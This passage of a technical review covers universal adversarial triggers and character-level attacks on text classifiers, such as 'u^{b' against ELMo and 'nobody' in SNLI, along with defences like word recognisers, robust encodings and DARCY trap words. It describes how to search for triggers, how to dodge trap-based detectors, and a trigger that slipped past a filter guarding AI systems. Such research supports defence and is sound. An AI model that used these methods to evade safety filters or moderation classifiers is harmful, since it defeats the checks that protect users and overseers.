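The left-hand term is the linear estimate. The right-hand term penalizes distant characters, and the penalty grows as the step size shrinks. Such a penalty is useful because the linear estimate becomes less reliable farther from the starting point. But text has no nearby points to move to, so a strong penalty can rule out every replacement.

Wallace and colleagues found that the linear estimate converged faster and used it in all their experiments. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later compared the methods on three-word prefixes for film reviews. On positive reviews, the linear method cut accuracy from 91.0% to 8.6%, while the nearest-neighbour method only cut it to 68.0%. On negative reviews, the linear method cut accuracy from 89.3% to 9.3%, and the nearest-neighbour method cut it to 39.0%. The gap disappeared on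 an easier target in SNLI, where a single word had to flip predictions from implication to contradiction and both methods cut accuracy to about 0.1%.

### Prefixes made of word pieces

An attacker who searches over characters can type exactly the string the search tested, but word pieces can change when the tokenizer splits the typed text again. For example, if a search against BERT chose nat followed by ##ure, the attacker would type "nature" in front of the review. The tokenizer keeps "nature" as one piece with its own vector, so the classifier receives a different input from the one the search scored. Li and colleagues give the example of ##oot, which becomes #, o and ##ot when typed at the start of a text.

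Wallace and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked GPT-2, a text-generating model that uses byte pair encoding. After each replacement, they converted the prefix back to text, split it into pieces again and continued from those. Their prefixes were usually three to six pieces long, and re-splitting them rarely disrupted the search. Li and colleagues avoided the problem in BERT by allowing only pieces that are whole words, which make up 76.6% of its vocabulary. In their experiments, this worked about as well as allowing every piece.

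Tokenization can still affect an attack on a character-based model. The search treated "u^{b" as one word, but many programs separate punctuation from letters before they pass text to a model. Such a program could split "u^{b" into several short words, and ELMo would give each its own vector. Wallace and colleagues do not report whether the prefix still works after such a split.

### Missing controls and later work

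The most important missing control is a set of random four-character strings. Without it, it is unclear how much of the drop from 89.1% to 51.5% came from the search and how much any strange word in front of a review would have caused. If random strings left the accuracy at 85%, the search would account for nearly all of the drop, but if they left it at 60%, the main finding would be that an odd first word makes the classifier much less accurate. The success of "m&s~" in the other direction is evidence against the idea that every odd string pushes reviews towards "negative", but odd strings could still garble the input.

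A stricter, fairer test of the gradient would draw many random strings, choose the one with the lowest loss on the development set, and compare it with "u^{b" on the test set. One pass of the gradient search tests about 200 strings, so a random search could try 200 for every pass with a similar amount of compute.

Arockiaraj and colleagues compared random search with gradient search for words. Their random search sampled words, selected them by loss and found "pointless sooooo lifeless", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews to 11.3%. Gradient search reduced it to 8.6%, a difference of 12 reviews out of 444. The gap was larger on negative reviews, where accuracy was 9.3% with gradient search and 20.3% with random search. The comparison favored random search because it allowed sentiment words, which lower accuracy a lot and are easy to find by chance. The results were also measured on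 development data instead of a separate test set. They don't directly show how random search would perform with four-character strings, but it came close enough to gradient search on positive reviews that the ELMo experiment needed the same control.

The experiment also covered only one classifier design, one dataset and one prefix length, whereas Wallace and colleagues tried word prefixes of up to ten words. They did not report how much the result varies between training runs, or whether "u^{b" works on a second classifier built on ELMo. The prefix might work there too, because such classifiers often share the same frozen language model and differ only in the layers on top.

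No one appears to have published a replication of the character attack on ELMo, so the figure of 51.5% still comes from a single experiment. The instructions that Wallace and colleagues released with their code explain how to train and attack a simple LSTM on the film reviews, but include no character attack. The closest later experiment is in *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021), which attacked the same kind of ELMo classifier with three-word prefixes found on a word2vec model. One of these prefixes cut the accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 32%. *MINIMAL* also describes searching over characters and word pieces when a model uses contextual embeddings, but reports no character prefixes.

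## Character prefixes compared with word prefixes, 2019–2026

Wallace and colleagues mostly used word prefixes, which lowered accuracy much more than "u^{b" did. Three words, "zoning tapping fiennes", cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. The two character prefixes had lowered the ELMo classifier's accuracy to just over 50%.

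### Prefixes of equal length

The word prefixes are also longer. Wallace and colleagues varied the number of words in the attack on positive reviews, so one can compare "u^{b", which counts as one word, with a single ordinary word.

| Prefix | Classifier's input | Accuracy without prefix | Accuracy with prefix | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u^{b | ELMo | 89.1% | 51.5% | 38 |
| One word | Word vectors | about 86% | 46% | 40 |
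| zoning tapping fiennes | Word vectors | 86.2% | 29.1% | 57 |
| Ten words | Word vectors | about 86% | 13% | 73 |

The difference between character and word prefixes nearly disappears when they are the same length. Behjati and colleagues reported a similar result at about the same time, in which adding a single word to the start of every text lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93% to 50%. If length is measured in characters typed, "u^{b" looks efficient because it takes five insertions, counting the space, while "zoning tapping fiennes" takes 23.

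The comparison is still loose because the two experiments differ in more than the kind of prefix. It is also unclear which word vectors the second classifier used. Wallace and colleagues name word2vec in their main text, but in the appendix, which contains the results for different lengths, they name GloVe, another set of vectors that do not change with context. The choice can matter a lot. When Li and colleagues ran the same attack on LSTM classifiers, it flipped the classification of 43% of positive film reviews to negative with GloVe vectors and 85% with FastText, a third set.

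The rules also favoured the character attack, since Wallace and colleagues describe a ban on sentiment words only for the word prefixes. Sentiment words can easily lower accuracy. Arockiaraj and colleagues put "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews, with no search, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 37.8%. A person might also hesitate over a review that begins that way, so it's debatable whether the classifier has made an error.

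However, the character search was harder, because a program could test every word in the film reviews as a one-word prefix but not all 78 million four-character strings. The best four-character string could therefore be considerably more damaging than "u^{b", and might be more damaging than the best single word.

### Word prefixes on an ELMo classifier

The fairest test would be to search for word prefixes and character prefixes on the same ELMo classifier, but nobody appears to have published one. In the closest experiment, Singla and colleagues transferred word prefixes from a word2vec classifier to an ELMo classifier.

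Singla and colleagues ran their search on artificial reviews instead of real ones. To create them, they started with a string of the form "the the the" and repeatedly swapped in words that made the word2vec classifier more confident of one label. This produced reviews such as "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall eye-catching captivating aptitude artistry passion". They then ran the usual gradient search on 300 of these reviews, where the original method would have used about 900 real ones.

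| Prefix | Reviews | Accuracy of word2vec classifier | Accuracy of ELMo classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| useless endurance useless | Positive | 93.6% → 9.6% | 86.2% → 32% |
| compassionately hickenlooper gaghan | Negative | 80.3% → 8.1% | 86.9% → 35% |

A search on the ELMo classifier itself would probably have found more damaging words. But the first prefix had an unfair advantage, because "useless" is plainly negative. Singla and colleagues removed sentiment words using the same lexicon as Wallace's group, but "useless" remained. The second prefix is a better comparison because two of its three words are surnames. It lowered accuracy by 52 points, compared with 38 for the character prefix "m&s~".

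ELMo therefore doesn't protect much against word prefixes, and three words damage it more than one four-character string does. Length alone could explain this difference, as there is no result for a single word on an ELMo film-review classifier.

### Why "nobody" works in SNLI

The best explanation of why word prefixes work comes from experiments on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of the second sentence in each pair. They chose the words by averaging the gradients of two classifiers with GloVe vectors, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. They then tested the words on a third classifier not used in the search, Decomposable Attention with ELMo vectors.

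| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Decomposable Attention with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Implication | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

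With "nobody" as the prefix, almost every implication pair was classified as a contradiction, probably because of how the dataset was made. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences to fit a given label and fell into habits, such as writing "nobody" when they needed a contradiction. Singla and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. A classifier trained on these pairs can learn that "nobody" means "contradiction" without comparing the sentences.

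Wallace and colleagues measured such habits with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a word occurs in 2,000 pairs and 1,800 of them are contradictions. Contradictions make up a third of the dataset, so with natural logarithms the PMI is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.333), or about 0.99. A word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, would score higher, at 1.10, although three cases could easily be due to chance. Wallace and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count, which lowers the first score to 0.91 and the second to 0.02.

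By pointwise mutual information (PMI), "nobody" is more closely tied to contradiction than any other word in SNLI. All ten trigger words aimed at "contradiction" ranked in the top 3% for that label. An attacker could also find effective words without gradients, by computing PMI from word counts in the dataset alone. Two of the highest-scoring words were "no", which cut Decomposable Attention's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, and "tv", which cut it to 1.45%.

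The match is much weaker for triggers aimed at "implication". Half of those ten words fell below the 85th percentile, including "conspicuous" at the 22nd and "environments" at the 31st. But these triggers mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that classifiers recognise implication mainly by the words the two sentences share, and one fixed word cannot add to that overlap in every pair. This would also explain why contradiction pairs were the most resistant. When "joyously" did change their label, it nearly always changed it to neutral.

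Singla and colleagues found further evidence that the first sentence hardly matters. They generated artificial second sentences without first sentences, used them to search for prefixes, and found "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats". Each prefix cut accuracy to below 1% on pairs where the first sentence implies the second.

Word counts do not explain every trigger. Wallace and colleagues also attacked systems that answer questions about a paragraph, adding text that contained a false answer. Surrounding that answer with high-PMI words worked only slightly better than adding it alone.

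### Film reviews and a random control

In film reviews, word counts explain only part of the effect. Li and colleagues found that the trigger words for their LSTM and convolutional classifiers nearly always came from reviews with the same label. "Feels" had the same label in all 12 cases and "Lawrence" in 11 of 12. But when they used the five words with the highest PMI as triggers, each fooled these classifiers only 10% to 50% of the time.

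PMI is probably a poor guide here because the dataset has only 6,920 training reviews. Thousands of words occur only a few times and always with the same label, so they get very high scores by chance. "Appears" had the same label in all 11 cases, yet ranked only 3,664th.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2021) ran the random control that the ELMo experiment lacked, but used words instead of characters. They drew 256 random three-word strings without sentiment words and kept the most damaging one.

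| Texts | Accuracy without prefix | Best of 256 random strings | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 89.0% | 49.2% | 18.9% |
| Negative film reviews | 82.6% | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| SNLI implication pairs | 89.8% | 0.36% | 0.00% |

Using the gradient to guide the search made a large difference on film reviews but almost none on the SNLI pairs, where effective words are so common that a random search finds them. The result for positive reviews also weakens the case that finding "u^{b" required a clever search. Picking the best of 256 random strings brought an ordinary LSTM down to 49.2%, slightly below the 51.5% that the gradient search reached on ELMo. But the classifiers and prefix lengths differ, so random characters might still do much worse against ELMo.

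### Transfer and shared embeddings

The SNLI trigger words worked as well on the ELMo classifier as on the classifiers used to find them. Averaged over five words, accuracy on implication pairs fell by 90 percentage points with ELMo and by 89 with each of the other two. The ELMo classifier used different word vectors but learned from the same sentence pairs, which again suggests that the dataset is the cause.

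Prefixes do not always transfer so completely. Wallace and colleagues designed one to make question-answering systems answer "New York" to any "where" question. It worked on 42.9% of such questions on the original system and 30.7% on one with ELMo. Deleting the tokens that did not help against ELMo raised the success rate on the ELMo system to 51.3%, so part of the prefix had been tailored to the original system.

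To test whether pretrained vectors also contribute, Li and colleagues combined three classifier designs with several kinds of vectors, keeping the pretrained ones fixed. They measured how often a three-word prefix made the classifiers label positive film reviews as negative.

| Classifier | No pretrained vectors | GloVe | FastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53% | 43% | 85% | 43% |
| Convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
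| Self-attention | 43% | 100% | 100% | 16% |

With GloVe or FastText, the self-attention classifier went from fairly resistant to completely vulnerable. BERT's contextual vectors made all three designs harder to attack.

Li and colleagues also found that prefixes tended to transfer best between classifiers with the same pretrained vectors, so a weakness in one popular set could affect every classifier built on it. They measured transfer as a percentage of a direct attack's success on the target. On Yelp reviews, prefixes found on a GloVe LSTM scored 31% and 73% on the other two GloVe designs, but only 0% to 31% on the FastText ones.

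Shared vectors cannot be the whole explanation, however. On film reviews, the same kind of prefix reached 82% to 100% on the FastText classifiers, even though GloVe and FastText are separate sets of vectors. Those classifiers had their training reviews in common. Li and colleagues also note that Yuan and colleagues (2021) found the opposite for attacks on single texts, where the classifier's design mattered more than its embeddings.

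The evidence also conflicts on how well prefixes transfer to BERT. Li and colleagues found that prefixes from GloVe and FastText classifiers hardly worked on BERT-based ones. But when Song and colleagues tested prefixes from an LSTM on a BERT classifier, accuracy fell by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. One possible reason for the difference is that Li's group froze BERT, which kept it from learning the links between words and labels in the reviews.

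### Possible explanations of "u^{b"

Word counts can't directly explain the effect of "u^{b", because the string almost certainly never occurs in the film reviews and so isn't associated with either label. They might explain it indirectly if ELMo's vector for "u^{b" happens to lie close to those of words that are common in negative reviews, because the classifier would then respond to the string as it does to those words. Comparing the vectors would be a simple check, but Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison.

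Another possibility is that the weakness lies in ELMo's language model, which had probably seen few strings like this in training. The BERT results offer some support for this. Prefixes that Li and colleagues found on an LSTM with frozen BERT vectors worked better on the other two BERT-based designs than prefixes found directly on those designs. However, these prefixes were made of ordinary words, and the classifiers were all trained on the same reviews.

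Testing "u^{b" on another task, with an ELMo classifier trained on SNLI, could help show whether the prefix disrupts ELMo in general or only resembles negative words. It should damage the SNLI classifier much more in the first case.

### Later searches

A filter for rare words would catch a prefix like "zoning tapping fiennes". Song and colleagues calculated that its words occur 14 times on average in the training reviews, compared with 6,700 for the words of a normal review. The filter would catch "u^{b" even more easily.

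They therefore searched for prefixes that look like ordinary English. Their method uses a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. It uses gradients to adjust the numbers so that the phrase raises the classifier's loss, but keeps them close to their starting values so that the phrase stays natural. After 256 separate starts, it selects a phrase by balancing how much it harms the classifier against how predictable its words are to GPT-2.

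The new attack's prefix "combined energy efficiency" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%, and its prefix "but neither the" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 43.0%. The older attack, an ordinary gradient search, cut accuracy further, to 9.1% and 18.9% respectively, but its prefixes were strings like "drown soggy timeout". Crowd workers judged texts from the new attack natural 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the older attack and 83% for unaltered text.

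Arockiaraj and colleagues tried to generate natural phrases by allowing only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and by penalising phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. Their prefix "irredeemably disgusting garbage" cut accuracy on positive reviews to 4%, but the phrase is itself harsh criticism of a film, so this is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier. They also retrained a classifier on freshly generated prefixes for 100 rounds. This raised its accuracy on attacked negative reviews from 3% to 49% without reducing its accuracy on clean text.

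Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, attacked BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Their search ignores the loss and looks for the prefix that most disturbs one of the model's inner layers, in the hope that the disturbance carries through to the label. It estimates the disturbance as

‖J (t′ − t)‖_q^q

where t and t′ are the vectors of the old and new prefix, J contains the slopes of the layer's outputs with respect to the prefix, and a larger q gives more weight to the biggest changes.

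The percentages below are the share of all predictions that the prefix changed. When two labels are equally common, a prefix that forces one label onto every text changes about half the predictions, so 50% is close to complete success. On film reviews, layerwise prefixes of one token changed 27% to 30% of predictions, and those of up to three tokens changed 45% to 46%. Prefixes of up to three tokens found by searching with the loss changed 42% to 46%.

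The layerwise prefixes transferred better than the loss-based ones, changing on average 9.3 points more predictions when moved to another model and 7.1 points more when moved to another task. On film reviews, the average gain between models was only 2.5 points. The comparison favoured the new method because its most promising prefix could be chosen from one per layer, while the older method produced only one. Neither search could have found "u^{b", because Tsymboi and colleagues excluded tokens made of symbols.

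Many such search methods now exist, mostly developed for attacks on text-generating models. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) brings more than 15 of them into one framework and compares 14 on four large language models under the same compute limit. Basic HotFlip came last. A method without gradients did about as well as a standard gradient method, which is another reason to want a random-search control for "u^{b". Ben-Tov and Sharif also found a universal trigger that got most unseen inputs past a filter that guards AI systems.

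Universal strings still work on current models. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a question about it and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Adding one short string per dataset to the end of each text changed the answer for 43% of unseen documents, while adding a neutral note changed none.

One of these strings also changed the answer for 90% to 100% of documents in five other datasets, which asked different questions. Links between words and labels in a single dataset cannot easily explain this. But Liu and colleagues searched only for strings that turned "yes" into "no", so this string may push the model towards "no" on any yes-or-no question.

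## Spelling correction, stable encodings and planted traps, 2019–2021

By 2019, training on attacked texts had given disappointing results. Some of the next defences cleaned up the text before classification, so that a misspelt word would look the same as the correct one. Another gave ELMo information about the shapes of letters, and another planted decoys for attackers searching for a universal prefix.

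### Recognising the words first

Pruthi and colleagues put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The recogniser uses the whole sentence to predict the intended word at each position, then passes its predictions on. Because it is a separate network, it can be trained on unlabelled text and used with any classifier.

The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of the letters in between, ignoring their order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation. "Natuee" differs from "nature" only in having an inner "e" instead of an "r", and the preceding word "human" is a further clue. A small bidirectional LSTM then picks each word from a vocabulary of 10,000. Pruthi and colleagues trained it to restore film reviews that they had randomly misspelt.

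About 5% of the words in the test reviews never appeared in the training reviews, and the recogniser often labels such words "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling them:

- Pass-through leaves the word as the author typed it.
- The neutral back-off replaces it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- The background back-off asks another recogniser, trained on 54,000 other film reviews, which knows about 78,000 words.

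They tested these on SST with BERT as the classifier. For each review, the attacker tried every permitted edit until one changed the label. To make two edits, the attacker kept the single edit that most reduced BERT's confidence, then tried every edit to the remaining words. The table also includes After the Deadline, an open-source spell-checker.

| Placed before BERT | Word errors | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
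|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, background | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training did much worse than the word recogniser, with 47.0% accuracy after one edit and 20.2% after two. Pruthi and colleagues found that it did not generalise to attacks on new words. The recogniser is trained directly to restore words, whereas adversarial training teaches the classifier about spelling only through review labels.

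The recogniser worked best against swaps of neighbouring letters. With the neutral back-off, BERT's accuracy was 88.3% on clean reviews and did not change after one or two swaps, because an inner swap does not change the recogniser's input. With pass-through, one swap lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 85.5%, because unknown words reached BERT with their letters still swapped.

The background version made the fewest mistakes in recognising words, yet the neutral version protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. They take one word, make all n permitted misspellings of it, and count how many different inputs reach the classifier after correction:

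sensitivity = average over sentences of (number of distinct inputs ÷ n)

If 100 misspellings reach the classifier as 30 different inputs, the sensitivity is 30%. Each distinct input gives the attacker another chance to find an error, so a wrong correction does limited harm if it is always the same one. For classifiers that read characters or word pieces, the sensitivity was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the background recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word.

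However, the neutral back-off can damage clean text. On a paraphrase-detection test, it replaced correctly spelt names, which lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% before any attack. Pass-through kept accuracy at 89.0% before any attack and scored 81.5% after two edits, although this test used only 200 examples.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton tested no prepended strings, so the recogniser's effect on "u^{b" can only be inferred. It would probably label the string "unknown". Pass-through, the default in the code they published as *Combating Adversarial Misspellings*, would then send the string to the classifier unchanged. The neutral back-off would replace it with "a", which should be nearly harmless. The background recogniser might turn it into a real word, and an attacker could then search for strings that it turns into a damaging one.

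### One code for a word and its typos

A recogniser can still make mistakes, and checking every possible attack on it takes far too long. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaced the recogniser with a fixed table that gives a word and most of its typos the same code. The classifier receives only these codes, so if every permitted misspelling of a sentence produces the same codes, none of them can change the label.

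Assigning codes to words is difficult because different words can share a typo. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with "at", "about", "aunt", "abrupt" and "abet". Both "at" and "aunt" can become "aut", and both "about" and "abrupt" can become "abrut". "Abet" shares typos with three of the others: "aet" with "at", "abnt" with "aunt" and "abot" with "about". These shared typos link all five words. Giving them all one code would make every typo harmless, but the classifier could no longer distinguish "at" from "about". Five separate codes would keep the words distinct, but an attacker could type "aut" for "aunt" and make the classifier read "at".

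One compromise puts "at", "aunt" and "abet" in one cluster and "about" and "abrupt" in another. When several words share a typo, the typo gets the code of the most frequent word, so "abot" gets the code for "about". A typo can then change the code of only one of these words, "abet", which is rare.

Jones and colleagues call the two aims stability (typos should not change the code) and fidelity (different words should keep different codes). The corresponding costs are

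instability = Σ ρ(w) × (number of codes that w and its typos can reach)

lost fidelity = Σ ρ(w) × |v_w − μ_w|²

where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, v_w is its one-hot vector, and μ_w is the average one-hot vector of its cluster, weighted by frequency. Merging a rare word with a common one costs little fidelity, because the average stays close to the common word. Merging two common words costs a lot.

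Suppose "at" makes up 60% of the occurrences of these five words, "about" 30%, "aunt" 5%, "abrupt" 4% and "abet" 1%. These frequencies are invented, but Jones and colleagues did use the weights of 0.7 for instability and 0.3 for lost fidelity.

| Clusters | Instability | Lost fidelity | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| at, aunt, abet / about, abrupt | 1.01 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
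| Every word separate | 1.12 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

The compromise has the lowest total. Its instability is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01, because only "abet" can reach two codes. The real method starts with 100,000 words, each in its own cluster, and repeatedly makes the merger that lowers the total most, until no merger lowers it. Each cluster's code is its most frequent word, so BERT still receives ordinary English words.

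Jones and colleagues allowed the attacker one typo in every word of a text, whereas Pruthi's group had allowed one or two typos in total. Even "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 possible versions, and an SST review has about 10⁹⁷ on average. But most of these versions produce the same few codes. In SST, 66% of reviews have only one possible sequence of codes, and most of the others have fewer than nine, so a program can run the classifier on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy against the worst permitted typos, which Jones and colleagues call robust accuracy.

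| System | SST, clean | SST, attacked | Six tasks, clean | Six tasks, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8% | 8.7% | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos | 92.2% | 17.1% | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with Pruthi's recogniser | 89.6% | 53.2% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with all linked words merged | 80.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with compromise clusters | 83.1% | 80.7% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

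The attacked columns give the exact worst-case accuracy for the encodings, but only the accuracy against a limited beam search for the other systems. A more thorough search would probably lower the other systems' accuracy further, so the real gap between the encodings and the recogniser is likely to be larger than 36 points.

On clean text, BERT with the compromise clusters was about ten points less accurate than ordinary BERT. Averaged over the six tasks, the encodings beat ordinary BERT only if at least about 14% of texts are attacked this heavily.

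The encodings also handled scrambled words. Shuffling the inner letters cut ordinary BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. When Jones and colleagues built the clusters to defend against this attack, accuracy was 81.4% with or without the shuffling, because shuffling doesn't change a word's first letter, last letter or set of inner letters.

The encodings would probably neutralise "u^{b". The string is not a permitted typo of any ordinary word, and the method gives all such strings a single code, which BERT reads as a masked word. "M&s~" would get the same code, so an attacker would gain nothing by searching for better combinations of symbols. An attacker could still insert real words, however, and search for damaging ones. The guarantee covers only typos in words already in the text. Jones and colleagues did not test added words, and describe attacks that insert whole sentences as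 harder to combine with their method.

### The limits on the attacker

Exact accuracies above 80% on film reviews made misspellings look like a solved problem. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues wrote that character-level attacks had "lost relevance" because of these two defences. In *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024), Peng, He and colleagues likewise described early attacks on single texts as easy to catch with spelling detection.

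Both defences had been tested against attackers restricted by strict rules. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who later broke both defences by lifting these rules, attackers could edit each word at most once, could not change its first or last letter, had to skip words of fewer than four letters, and could use only lowercase English letters. The two papers differ on some points.

| Rule | Pruthi and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
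|---|---|---|
| Edits per word | One | One |
| Words edited per text | One or two | Any number |
| First and last letters | Fixed | Fixed |
| Words under four letters | Off limits | Allowed |
| Common function words | Off limits | Allowed |
| New characters | Lowercase English letters; replacements only from neighbouring keys | Lowercase English letters |
| Adding or removing spaces | Not allowed | Not allowed |

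The rules are meant to keep every word readable, which is reasonable. But a reader can often judge a review correctly without being able to read every word, and a spammer has no reason to follow the rules. The dot in "st.upid", which misled Perspective in 2017, already breaks them because it is not a letter. "U^{b" breaks them by adding a new word and using symbols.

### Look-alike characters and pictures of letters

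Replacing "a" with "â" also breaks the rule about lowercase English letters. Eger and colleagues studied such replacements with VIPER, a program that gives each character a fixed probability of being replaced by a similar-looking one. It chooses at random and needs no access to the model.

To handle these characters, Eger and colleagues extended ELMo's table from 256 entries to the first 30,000 Unicode characters. ELMo still learned almost nothing about what characters look like. The characters whose vectors were closest to that of "e" were mostly unrelated to it, and many were Chinese. Eger and colleagues therefore trained another version, VELMo, whose character vectors come from images. VELMo draws each character on a grid of 24 by 24 pixels and joins the rows into a vector of 576 numbers, which stays fixed during training. "E" and "é" have similar vectors because they share most of their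 pixels.

The image vectors did make representations more stable. Eger and colleagues compared each sentence's vector with the vectors of its altered version and a random other sentence. The table shows the share of cases in which the altered version was closer, when letters were replaced with characters that the Unicode standard describes as variants of the same letter.

| Characters replaced | Standard vectors | Image vectors |
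|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 99% |
| 20% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 38% | 81% |
| 100% | 1% | 34% |

This helped surprisingly little in actual tasks. With the standard version, replacing 40% of the characters cut part-of-speech tagging accuracy to below 60% of its level on clean text. The image vectors alone made results slightly worse on this task and on splitting sentences into phrases. Eger and colleagues suspect that ELMo's later layers dampen the vectors' effect.

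The image vectors became useful when combined with adversarial training. With half the characters replaced, training on altered text raised the part-of-speech score by about 12 points, measured as a percentage of the clean score, and adding image vectors increased the gain to about 20 points. Training on random replacements also helped, but less than training on look-alikes. The model apparently has to learn that characters may be wrong before it uses their shapes.

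A much simpler defence replaces every unusual character with the standard one that looks most like it. This almost completely undid an attack that only added accents, but it did worse on more varied look-alikes, where image vectors with adversarial training usually worked better.

The only classification task was detecting toxic comments. With 10% of characters replaced, 24.1% of toxic comments received a lower toxicity score. Changes to offensive words had the most effect. In one example, accenting a single letter in an insult lowered the score, a sum over six kinds of toxicity, from 3.29 to 0.11. In 55% of the successful attacks, VIPER happened to alter a word from a list of 20 offensive ones, so an attacker who targeted such words would probably do better.

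Neither the image vectors nor the replacement rule is designed to stop "u^{b". All four characters are on an ordinary keyboard, so the rule probably would not change them, and nothing in their shapes shows that the string is meaningless. The prefix might fail on VELMo simply because VELMo is a different network, but an attacker could run a new search on it. Eger and colleagues tested only random replacements, not optimised prefixes.

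### Traps for universal triggers

Correcting spelling cannot stop prefixes such as "zoning tapping fiennes", because the words are spelt correctly. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, tested this by using Pruthi's recogniser to detect word triggers. It ranked a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random clean one between 50% and 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

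Their own defence, DARCY, exploits the way the attacker searches. A gradient search looks for words that strongly push the classifier towards one label, so DARCY deliberately creates such words and watches for them:

1. For each label, choose a few trap words. In one example, "queen gambit" is the trap for "positive".
2. Add the trap words to some training texts with other labels, and relabel these copies. A negative review that begins with "queen gambit" now counts as positive.
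3. Train the classifier on the original texts and the altered copies together. It learns that the trap words mean "positive", which gives the attacker's search an easy way to lower its loss.
4. Train a small detector to recognise texts with trap words from the output of the classifier's last layer.

The training loss in step 3 is

L = L_original + γ L_trap

where γ sets how much the altered copies count. The detector reads the classifier's last layer because the search may find a word with a similar vector instead of the exact trap word, and a plain text comparison would miss it.

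Le and colleagues tested DARCY on four datasets with convolutional, recurrent and BERT classifiers. With five traps per label, it caught 95.4% to 100% of attacked texts and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 11% of clean ones. On SST, it caught at least 99.3% and flagged at most 2.4%. The traps had little effect on the classifiers' performance on clean text.

DARCY was also tested against attackers who try to avoid its traps. One skipped the 20 most promising words at each step of the search, since the traps should be among them. A single trap per label caught only 1.6% of these attacks on BERT with SST, but five per label caught 89.4%, and between 71.5% and 100% across all the tests. Another attacker knew about the traps and trained a copy of the detector to help avoid them. This reduced detection to nearly zero with one trap per label, but with ten or more, DARCY still caught over 98% of attacks.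 An attacker with access to the detector itself could evade it much more often, however many traps there were.

The false alarms may be a bigger problem in practice. When Peng and colleagues retested DARCY in 2024, it caught 85% to 100% of the original kind of trigger but wrongly flagged 1.6% to 41.3% of clean texts, and it missed newer triggers far more often. Even at a 2% false-alarm rate, about 20 of every 21 alarms would be false if one text in 1,000 carried a trigger and the detector caught them all.

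DARCY's traps were whole words, and Le and colleagues did not test the defence on ELMo or against character prefixes. A search limited to four characters cannot produce "queen gambit", so it would probably miss such a trap and might still find something like "u^{b". A defender could plant short strings of symbols instead, which a character search should find in the same way, but no one appears to have tried this. An attacker could also avoid the traps by searching on another model. When Le and colleagues simulated an attacker who searched on an imitation of the defended classifier, the traps still worked to some degree on three datasets, but not on SST.

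## Character edits against models that read word pieces, 2020–2026

HotFlip and the search that found "u^{b" both relied on the target model having a vector for every character. BERT has vectors only for word pieces, so an attacker misspelling a word cannot compute a gradient for each letter. Researchers have got around this mainly by replacing whole pieces inside a word, which still allows gradients, or by measuring the effect of many edits directly, without gradients.

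### Why the gradient stops at word pieces

In BERT, gradients of the loss can be computed for the word-piece vectors but not for the characters, because the tokenizer finds the pieces by matching strings against a list, and that step is not differentiable.

BERT's vocabulary contains "boston" as a single piece, but "bosfon" becomes bo, ##sf, ##on. HotFlip's formula can estimate the effect of replacing the piece "boston" with another single piece, such as "london". But changing "t" to "f" replaces one piece with three and shifts every later piece by two places. An attacker could treat this as a replacement at every later position, as HotFlip did for insertions within a word, but the estimate would then add up the effects of many large changes.

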